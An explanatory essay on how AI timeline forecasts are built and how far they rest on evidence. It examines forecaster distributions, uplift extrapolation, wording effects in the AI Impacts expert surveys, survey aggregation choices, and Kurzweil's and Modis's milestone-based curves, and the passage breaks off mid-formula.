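# Can long-range forecasts of transformative AI rest on evidence?

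## What would it mean for an AI timeline to rest on evidence?

Transformative AI is AI that causes a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when a specified AI event will happen, such as the arrival of transformative AI or software companies no longer needing human programmers. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around such timelines, and forecast dates range from 2027 to the twenty-second century.

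The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which in 2016 was making the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by its effects on the world, so a system could qualify while lacking consciousness and many human abilities. A more detailed version of the definition covers AI that meets any of these descriptions:

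- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky conceded that even this version leaves plenty of room for individual judgement. Coefficient Giving's later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, stresses that the term implies a far more extreme change than people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

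The 2016 essay also forecast at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky added that he had seen no data or arguments that justified confidence about timelines, and that his estimate drew on many undocumented conversations that readers could not check.

### How to read a timeline

For example, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, released *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) in August 2026. The update gives a distribution from each of the three for when the Automated Coder would arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

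| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The middle column holds the medians: each forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that date as after it. The outer columns enclose 80% of the probability, leaving a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. Lifland's distribution is very lopsided, with two and a half years between the 10% date and the median and more than forty years between the median and the 90% date. His 2030 median alone does not show this. The three colleagues work with the same model and much the same evidence, but their medians span 26 months.

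Timelines are also conditional. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a standing panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals across non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Since a median date implies a 50% chance by then, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The same calculation gives roughly 60% by 2065, so the panel's even-odds date falls between 2050 and 2065.

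A probability distribution does not show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains the problem with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The observer might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at one third, the share among the faces seen. But the evidence guarantees only one sixth, and the probability could be as high as four sixths if all the hidden faces carry stars. The paper is about catastrophic risk, but the point also applies to dates. Two forecasters may both say "50% by 2035", one based on a long series of measurements and the other because they have no idea either way.

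### The five steps of a forecast

Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024) separates predictions from explicit quantitative models from those based on individual judgement. Both kinds involve the same five steps, even if a person who just names a year doesn't write them down. The forecaster chooses a target, relevant data, and a curve or probability model to describe the data, then extrapolates to the target and combines the result with other estimates.

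A small model from Lifland and colleagues makes the steps visible. The target is the Automated Coder. The data concern uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up human work, here the work of programmers at AI companies. The curve is an exponential: the authors assume that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, doubles at a constant interval. If uplift is now U₀, the doubling time is d months and the target requires an uplift of U*, then

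months remaining = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The extrapolation is arithmetic once the inputs are set, but everything else takes judgement. For present uplift, Kokotajlo had three sources. A study by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found values between 1.04 and 1.2, a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic averaged 4, and another researcher privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overrate their gains. Two is a sensible estimate from this evidence, but no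 calculation produces it. Using 1.2 in the formula instead moves the date to May 2029, and using 4 moves it to September 2027.

The required level is even harder to observe, since no company has yet reached it. An earlier version of the forecast used the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. That single shift includes the effects of new measurements, which pointed to a faster trend, and of Kokotajlo's decision to cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

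Combining methods also requires judgement. By August the authors had three ways to set the Automated Coder's requirements, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, and each author chose their own weights for the three.

### Three roles for milestones

Forecasters use the word "milestone" for events that play quite different roles in an argument. A historical milestone is a past event used as a data point. The standard example is the invention of agriculture. Karnofsky counted it and the industrial revolution as two epochal changes in about 10,000 years, and argued from them that nobody should dismiss another as unprecedented.

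A target milestone is the event whose date is being forecast, such as transformative AI. An intermediate milestone is an earlier, checkable event that can be used to test or update that forecast. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on short-range questions) said 2028. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best AI could do tasks of an hour and a half at that success rate. Within three weeks, METR had published a figure of just over three hours for a new Anthropic model, close to what the panel expected for the end of the year.

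The same event can be the target of one forecast and an intermediate milestone in another. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, which would be a milestone for anyone forecasting an economic transformation. Reaching that milestone would be evidence about the transformation only if automated coding leads to wider economic change, which is a further assumption.

### Guesses with numbers, or useful bounds

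Some critics regard long-range AI forecasts as guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction from similar past cases, deduction from a trusted theory, or personal judgement backed by a track record. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Human extinction through AI has no comparable cases and no such theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of its probability "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that success at predicting elections would not show skill at predicting something so different.

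Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about extinction risk, but much of their argument also applies to timelines. Transformative AI has never happened either, and they describe the assumptions behind estimates of AGI from the brain's computation as far more tenuous than those of asteroid science. Their point about scoring applies less well, because much of it depends on the event being rare. They calculate that a forecaster who rounds every tiny probability up to 1% would look as good as a perfect one until someone had scored about a hundred million forecasts. Timelines usually put large probabilities on events within a few years or decades, and errors in such forecasts show up much sooner.

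Karnofsky (2021) took the opposing view, accepting most of the criticism but rejecting its conclusion. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended a model by Ajeya Cotra that estimates when enough computing power to train a brain-sized AI will become affordable. He agreed that real development would almost certainly not follow the path in the model, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle, but he thought the model could still rule out some positions. He put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, and could understand estimates from 25% to 75%. For 2100, his estimate was two in three, and he considered anything from one in three to about 90% defensible. For 2036, he had little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 50%.

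Those bounds allow for real disagreement but exclude anyone who puts the chance by 2060 at 1%. Karnofsky set them at the point where he found a view hard to sympathise with, rather than calculating them from the model. They are also out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that the model's central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, even though many of its assumptions held up, and puts the current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A median in the late 2020s lies outside the range Karnofsky allowed for 2036.

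### Three tests

Whether a particular timeline is a guess or a useful bound depends on how it does on three tests.

**Independent inputs.** Someone must be able to measure a forecast's inputs without relying on the forecaster's view of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), rates trends in computing power "high" for robustness and predictions of specific dates "low". The review also describes a METR trial in which experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 believed they had worked 20% faster but had worked 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured is a reason to be careful with any forecast built on self-reports.

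**The forecast date should be stable under other defensible choices.** The uplift formula gave dates about twenty months apart for two starting values that each have some evidence behind them. That spread is small for planning a decade ahead but serious for planning next year. Models based on the brain are much less stable. According to Sarma and colleagues, modest changes in the assumed efficiency of biological brains can shift the date by decades. They also found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models.

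For a forecast to rest on evidence, it must be possible to score it and find it wrong. This requires resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's rules for AGI specify the quality of the human workers, the share of their tasks that AI must perform and a maximum cost relative to human labour. A majority of the panel then decides whether the criteria have been met. "Comparable to the industrial revolution" is much less specific, which makes a forecast that uses it harder to score.

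Some older predictions of human-level AI have already passed their dates and failed. But AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score forecasters on how closely they dated it, as Sarma and colleagues point out. For forecasts whose dates still lie ahead, the third test has to rely on intermediate observations, but a forecast can still fail it. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from a METR report that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had put the chance of such a speed-up by then below 4%. They concluded that their model had been wrong and moved their dates earlier. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team, to arrive in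 2027 unless developers slow down substantially. It is less clear how large the correction should be, because METR's estimate is imprecise. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

### Why long-range forecasts still matter in late 2026

Although some forecasts now give dates like 2027, older forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead are useful because people can begin to compare them with events. Karnofsky's 20-year forecast has passed its halfway point, but it gave only a 10% chance, so reaching 2036 without transformative AI would count only slightly against it. Shorter forecasts can be checked sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that most had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did.

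Some targets may also remain far away. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, was 2116. The wording of the question explains some of that gap. But as Convergence Analysis notes, a capability in a laboratory does not by itself change an economy. Factories in the United States had used electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. That delay may not repeat, because software spreads faster than electric motors did and very capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on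 jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because they are forecasting different events.

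## How far does the date move with the event and the wording of the question?

Sarma and colleagues sort the events that forecasters predict into three stages. The capability stage begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The deployment stage begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. The transformation of society begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a large scale. Most forecasting methods try to date the capability stage, which comes first but is hard to confirm because tests show skill at narrow tasks more easily than broad competence in real work.

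### What each target requires

Even within the capability stage, the bar varies. The Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 has to replace only one kind of worker. OpenAI's charter sets the bar for AGI at "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI has to match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

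The same term can also refer to different levels of ability. In a survey published in 2016, Müller and Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The research project AI Impacts uses it for machines that outperform human workers at every task. A system could meet the first definition years before it met the second.

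People use the word "timelines" even more loosely in everyday conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events it can refer to, including the first system with some stated capability, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction. Disagreement can be quite small when forecasters are dating the same event. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues put it above 50%.

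Some forecasters define transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, often as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. At 30% a year, output would double in under three years. This target belongs to the last stage, so it requires more than capable AI. Factories, energy supplies, customers and laws must also allow output to grow that fast. Economic statistics can settle whether growth has reached that rate, but only afterwards. Someone could expect HLMI by 2035 and, without contradiction, doubt that the economy will ever grow by 30% a year.

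Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, deals with vagueness by writing tests into its questions. For its "weak" AGI question, someone must publicly announce a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, at the standard of the silver Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense;
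- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The "strong" question has a harder list:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio;
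- put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from ordinary instructions, given suitable robot hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions from many subjects, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Both questions require a unified system, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs.

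Observers can score these criteria, but the lists combine very different tasks. A system that did most office work superbly would still fail the strong test if it could not build the model car. But Sarma and colleagues think that checkable criteria usually make a target narrower and therefore easier to reach, and that this is why forecasting platforms give earlier dates than surveys with sweeping definitions. In early 2026 the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2033. The 2023 survey median for HLMI was 2047, although the researchers surveyed also gave their answers more than two years before the Metaculus forecast.

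People still disagree when a question's criteria are precise. The Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters, experts and the public the same definition for its question about eight-hour software tasks, but the median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### A bundle is as late as its slowest part

Each Metaculus question sets several requirements, and its target is reached only when one system has met them all, so the date depends on whichever requirement is met last. The same is true of "every task" and "all occupations", which include thousands of requirements.

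Suppose that a target has three components, such as conversation, programming and robotics. Each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and they are independent of one another. The chance that all three arrive by 2030 is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

For the whole bundle to have an even chance of arriving by 2030, each component would need a chance of about 79%. Suppose instead that each component has a median of 2030 and, until it arrives, the same chance of arriving in every year from 2026. The median for the bundle is then about 2035, five years later than for any single component.

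The same chips, money and research methods drive progress in all three components, so if one arrives early, the others probably will too. If they always arrived together, the chance of getting all three would be 50%, the same as for each one. The actual chance therefore lies between 50% and the 12.5% that would apply if the components were independent. A reader who sees only the final date cannot tell how strong a link the forecaster assumed.

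A forecast date also moves later when stages follow one another, because their delays add up. If a capability arrives in 2032, deployment takes five years, and the effects take another five to show in national statistics, the transformation is dated to 2042.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence on how wording affects forecast dates comes from AI Impacts, which asked researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738. The 2023 survey, conducted in October (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), drew from six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses.

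According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team wrote to everyone it could contact who had recently published at the six venues, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to join or stay away. The team paid respondents. Before launch, it had test subjects talk through the questions aloud to find out how they understood them. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

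People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

AI Impacts assigned versions of the questions at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one on full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations instead of tasks. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

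The combined forecast put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, those dates were 2037 and 2116. A year earlier, the 50% dates had been 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. Reanalyzing old answers can also shift a date slightly. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the 50% date for HLMI in the 2022 survey as 2059, but it became 2060 after the team improved its code and data cleaning.

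### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asked about dates in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL). A person with a clear probability distribution in mind would describe the same distribution either way.

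Respondents did not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, set out the raw answers before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
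| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

In the fixed-probabilities version, which asked people for a year, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 20 years away. In the fixed-years version, which asked for a probability, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. After curve fitting, Grace and colleagues found the same doubling, from 17 years to 34, or from 2040 to 2057 when counted from 2023. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two versions equally.

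The effect also appears for a single ordinary job. When respondents gave the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median was 50%. When other respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose a date later than 2043. A 50% chance by 2043 was therefore the median forecast under the first wording but a late one under the second.

The two versions may produce different dates because they give people different numbers to start from, though this is conjecture. Someone who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may spread their probability across that range. Someone who has to name the year of a 90% chance must accept that the event will almost certainly happen at some point, and then choose the scale of years without help. AI Impacts has found that asking about fixed years gave later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, but Grace and colleagues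 do not know which version is more accurate.

### Why two similar questions differ by 69 years

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, with FAOL forecast 69 years later. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job that consists of those tasks, so FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or before it. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups who answered them cannot explain a gap this large.

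The two groups probably had different things in mind. Taken literally, the medians imply that humanity will have AI that does everything better and then leave it unused for several generations. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, questions whether respondents really expect this.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest several causes, including a difference in the instructions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for war or collapse. This can't explain most of the gap. The median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, and the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%. For disruption alone to turn 50% into 10%, respondents would have to think it had an 80% chance of stopping progress. Adamczewski's averages of 55% and 25% would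 still require a chance of more than half.

The survey has some evidence against another suggestion, that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". FAOL respondents first had to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, whose work is partly physical, came third with 56. These are mostly desk or laboratory jobs, which suggests that respondents were not thinking mainly of physical work.

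The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before they reached the FAOL question, respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of a job that would be automated later than most. That exercise makes people consider jobs separately and look for the one that will take longest to automate. The HLMI group went straight to the question about "every task", a phrase that is easy to read as "AI that is generally very good".

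Respondents may also have misread feasibility as adoption. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. But an occupation involves employers, licences and customers, and it is hard to picture its automation without picturing people losing their jobs. In a review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment. If specialists read the question that way, some of the researchers who spent a quarter of an hour on the survey probably did too. The FAOL date of 2116 may therefore be partly a forecast of capability and partly one of deployment, and nobody can tell from the answers how much each contributed.

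Other answers also imply that AI will master a whole set of tasks sooner than one task in the set. Respondents expected AI to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or by 2050. Yet the date for HLMI, which includes everything that human mathematicians do, was 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a median chance of 5% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, but 10% that machines could do every task by then, including all of an AI researcher's. The questions went to different people, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, but the combined forecasts cannot all be right.

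### From individual answers to one date

To turn thousands of answers into one curve, an analyst has to fit a distribution to each person's three points and then combine the distributions. Adamczewski reran the analysis of the 2023 data with different choices at each step.

The original analysis used gamma distributions, which are curves with two adjustable parameters, so each curve could pass through two of a person's points but usually not all three. The fitting method made this worse by treating an error of five percentage points near 99% as no more serious than the same error near 50%. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through every point. The combined forecast hardly changed, apparently because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

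How the curves are combined matters far more. AI Impacts took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, and Adamczewski took the median. If three experts give a 2%, 10% and 90% chance of an event by 2050, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. If their figures for 2100 are 10%, 95% and 99%, the mean is 68% and the median is 95%. The median curve starts lower and ends higher, so it climbs more steeply, because the median doesn't depend on how far out the extreme answers lie.

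Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would have produced a useless forecast, because a few people had typed enormous numbers. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, while the median was 70.

Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two versions of one question. The results look like this:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
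|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's figure for the FAOL median is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The new central date of 2073 comes mainly from the merger. When Adamczewski applied the new methods to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates stayed very close to the originals. The switch from mean to median mostly affects the outer dates. Under the original method, FAOL does not reach an 80% chance until 2843, because a minority of respondents thought it very unlikely for centuries, and their answers affect the mean much more than the median.

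Neither choice is clearly right. Adamczewski has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they barely change the result. Using the median changes it a lot, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. Merging the questions is also debatable. It produces a single headline date, but if some FAOL respondents were really forecasting deployment, 2073 doesn't correspond to any one event.

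A single date also leaves out how widely the experts disagreed. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. The published charts included a much narrower band around the average curve. That band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as before. The experts seem to have underestimated their disagreement. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

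Articles that report a date from the survey mostly give only the earlier of its two headline dates, which are 69 years apart. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Reporting can even turn an estimate of expert opinion into a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) described the mismatch. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" would answer 23%, while seeing no chance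 that most panellists will choose it. The institute has since corrected its wording, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

### Do the surveys measure anything except wording?

A sceptic might suspect that researchers have no settled opinion and make one up to suit the question, since one change that should not matter moves the date by 17 years and another moves it by 69. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable, rather than say that experts disagree.

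The usual reply is that forecast dates have moved earlier whatever the definition. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor (FAOL). On Metaculus, the median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and Sarma and colleagues report a similar shift on questions that include robotics. They consider the move toward earlier dates robust, but the exact dates highly sensitive to definitions and methods.

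Wording can explain why two questions produce different dates in the same year, but not why the same question produces a different date a year later. Grace and colleagues also found that the wider pool of publication venues had no notable effect on opinion, and that for FAOL the shift was too large to put down to chance among respondents to the fixed-probabilities version. For HLMI, even the fixed-years version, which gives later dates, put an even chance 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for the combined figure a year before.

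But the movement was less uniform than the headline medians suggest. Of the 32 individual tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. On average their dates moved one year earlier, which is odd when the date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier. Distant dates have more room to move, which explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that answers about very broad, remote events respond strongly to the general mood, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both launched between the two surveys. Over the longer run, from 2016 to 2023, the 50% date for FAOL moved earlier but the 10% date moved later.

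The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers and Metaculus forecasters follow the same news and read each other's predictions. When they all revise in the same direction, they may be responding to the same few events. It was reasonable to respond to those events. So the surveys are decent evidence that informed people came to expect advanced AI sooner, but poor evidence for 2047 or any other particular year.

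AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but gives no new median for HLMI or FAOL. On at least one question, the expected date seems to have moved later. Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, four years later than the 2023 figure. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved such a problem in the month the results were published.

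## How is a date derived from a list of history's turning points?

Forecasters who use a list of history's turning points measure the gap between each one and the next, notice that the gaps have become shorter, and extend the pattern to turning points that have not happened yet. This method seems better grounded in evidence than surveys of researchers, which rely on opinion, because historians know roughly when the printing press or the transistor appeared.

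### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

The best-known charts of this kind come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted a "singularity", a period of extremely rapid change in which people merge with their technology and become far more intelligent. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" has one point for each major event in biological and technological history. A point's horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. Life took about two billion years to produce cells with nuclei, while the World Wide Web followed the personal computer by fourteen years. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

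Kurzweil's source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite research papers for individual events, such as a study of carbon particles in very old rocks from Greenland. Papers like these can support the date of an event, but not the decision to include that event and leave out another. Kurzweil thought his selection made no difference. He plotted fifteen lists from different sources on one chart and found the same trend with more scatter.

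The line ends about thirty years before the book came out. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), it implied that major inventions should now arrive about a week apart. On a line with this slope, each gap is roughly a fixed fraction of the event's age, so the gap is thousands of years for an event ten thousand years ago and days for one last month. The gap therefore shrinks to nothing at whatever date the chart's maker calls the present. Kevin Kelly made this point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, noting that a chart drawn by Benjamin Franklin in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800.

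Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because one cannot extend a straight line this way on a logarithmic time axis. He wrote that the charts were only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past, so by his own account they do not contain a date.

### How Modis built his list

One source in Kurzweil's book does lead to dates. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, wanted to measure how the complexity of the universe had grown since the Big Bang. He began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice could be biased, so for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) he collected lists made by other people. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", with 47 events, and shorter lists from the *Encyclopaedia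 Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer.

Modis sorted the lists' 302 combined entries into a histogram, which shows how many fall into each period, or "bucket". The buckets range from decades in the modern era to billions of years in the early universe, and Modis chose their widths so that each one caught a single cluster of entries. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone. The 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both dated to 1995. Averaging produced some odd dates, such as 55 million years ago for the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which the source lists put at about 65 million years ago.

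Modis was open about the weaknesses of his data. He counted thirteen lists in the 2002 paper, but in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he referred to fifteen and said that only twelve were independent. Boyer's list had no dates, so Modis added them, and another list consisted of his own guesses. He thought that the other twelve had heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Most lists covered only their compiler's speciality, which gave some periods more weight than others.

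The lists' gap in recent history matters most for a forecast. Only one of the twelve lists by other people, Sagan's, reached the twentieth century, and it combined modern science, space travel and weapons of mass destruction in one entry. Modis added his own list partly to fill this gap. The milestones of 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and 1995 therefore depend mainly on his judgement.

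### Turning gaps into amounts of change

Dates alone do not show how much each milestone changed the world. Modis supplied a rule:

importance = change × time until the next milestone.

The idea is that a turning point matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, since each is among the most important events in history. If I is this shared importance and Δt is the gap to the next milestone, the change from a milestone is I/Δt. With I set to 1, three entries work out as follows:

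- The Renaissance and the printing press came 539 years before 2000, and the Industrial Revolution 223 years before. The gap is 316 years, so the change is 1/316, or about 0.003.
- From the Industrial Revolution to modern physics, electricity and the car, the gap is 123 years and the change is about 0.008.
- From DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy to the Internet, the gap is 45 years and the change is about 0.022.

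By this rule, the inventions of around 1950 changed the world seven times as much as the Renaissance did. The calculation uses only the dates of the turning points. If another compiler put the personal computer halfway between 1950 and 1995, the gap after 1950 would halve, and the change credited to DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy would double.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still defends treating all milestones as equally important as a simplification, arguing that each was big enough to reshape what came after it. He calls the whole approach a heuristic rather than a precise measurement.

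### Two curves through the same past

Modis fitted curves to the amount of change at each milestone, using the milestone's number (first, second, third and so on) instead of the calendar year. The rule can then be rearranged as Δt = I/change to calculate the time between a milestone and the next from the change the curve gives.

He tried an exponential curve, on which each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. He also tried a logistic curve, which describes growth towards a ceiling, such as that of rabbits in a fenced field. Total change then follows an S-shape, and change per milestone follows a bell shape, rising almost exponentially at first and falling after the midpoint. In the 2002 fit, with n as the milestone's number, the formulas are

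exponential: change = e^(0.7554n − 23.749)

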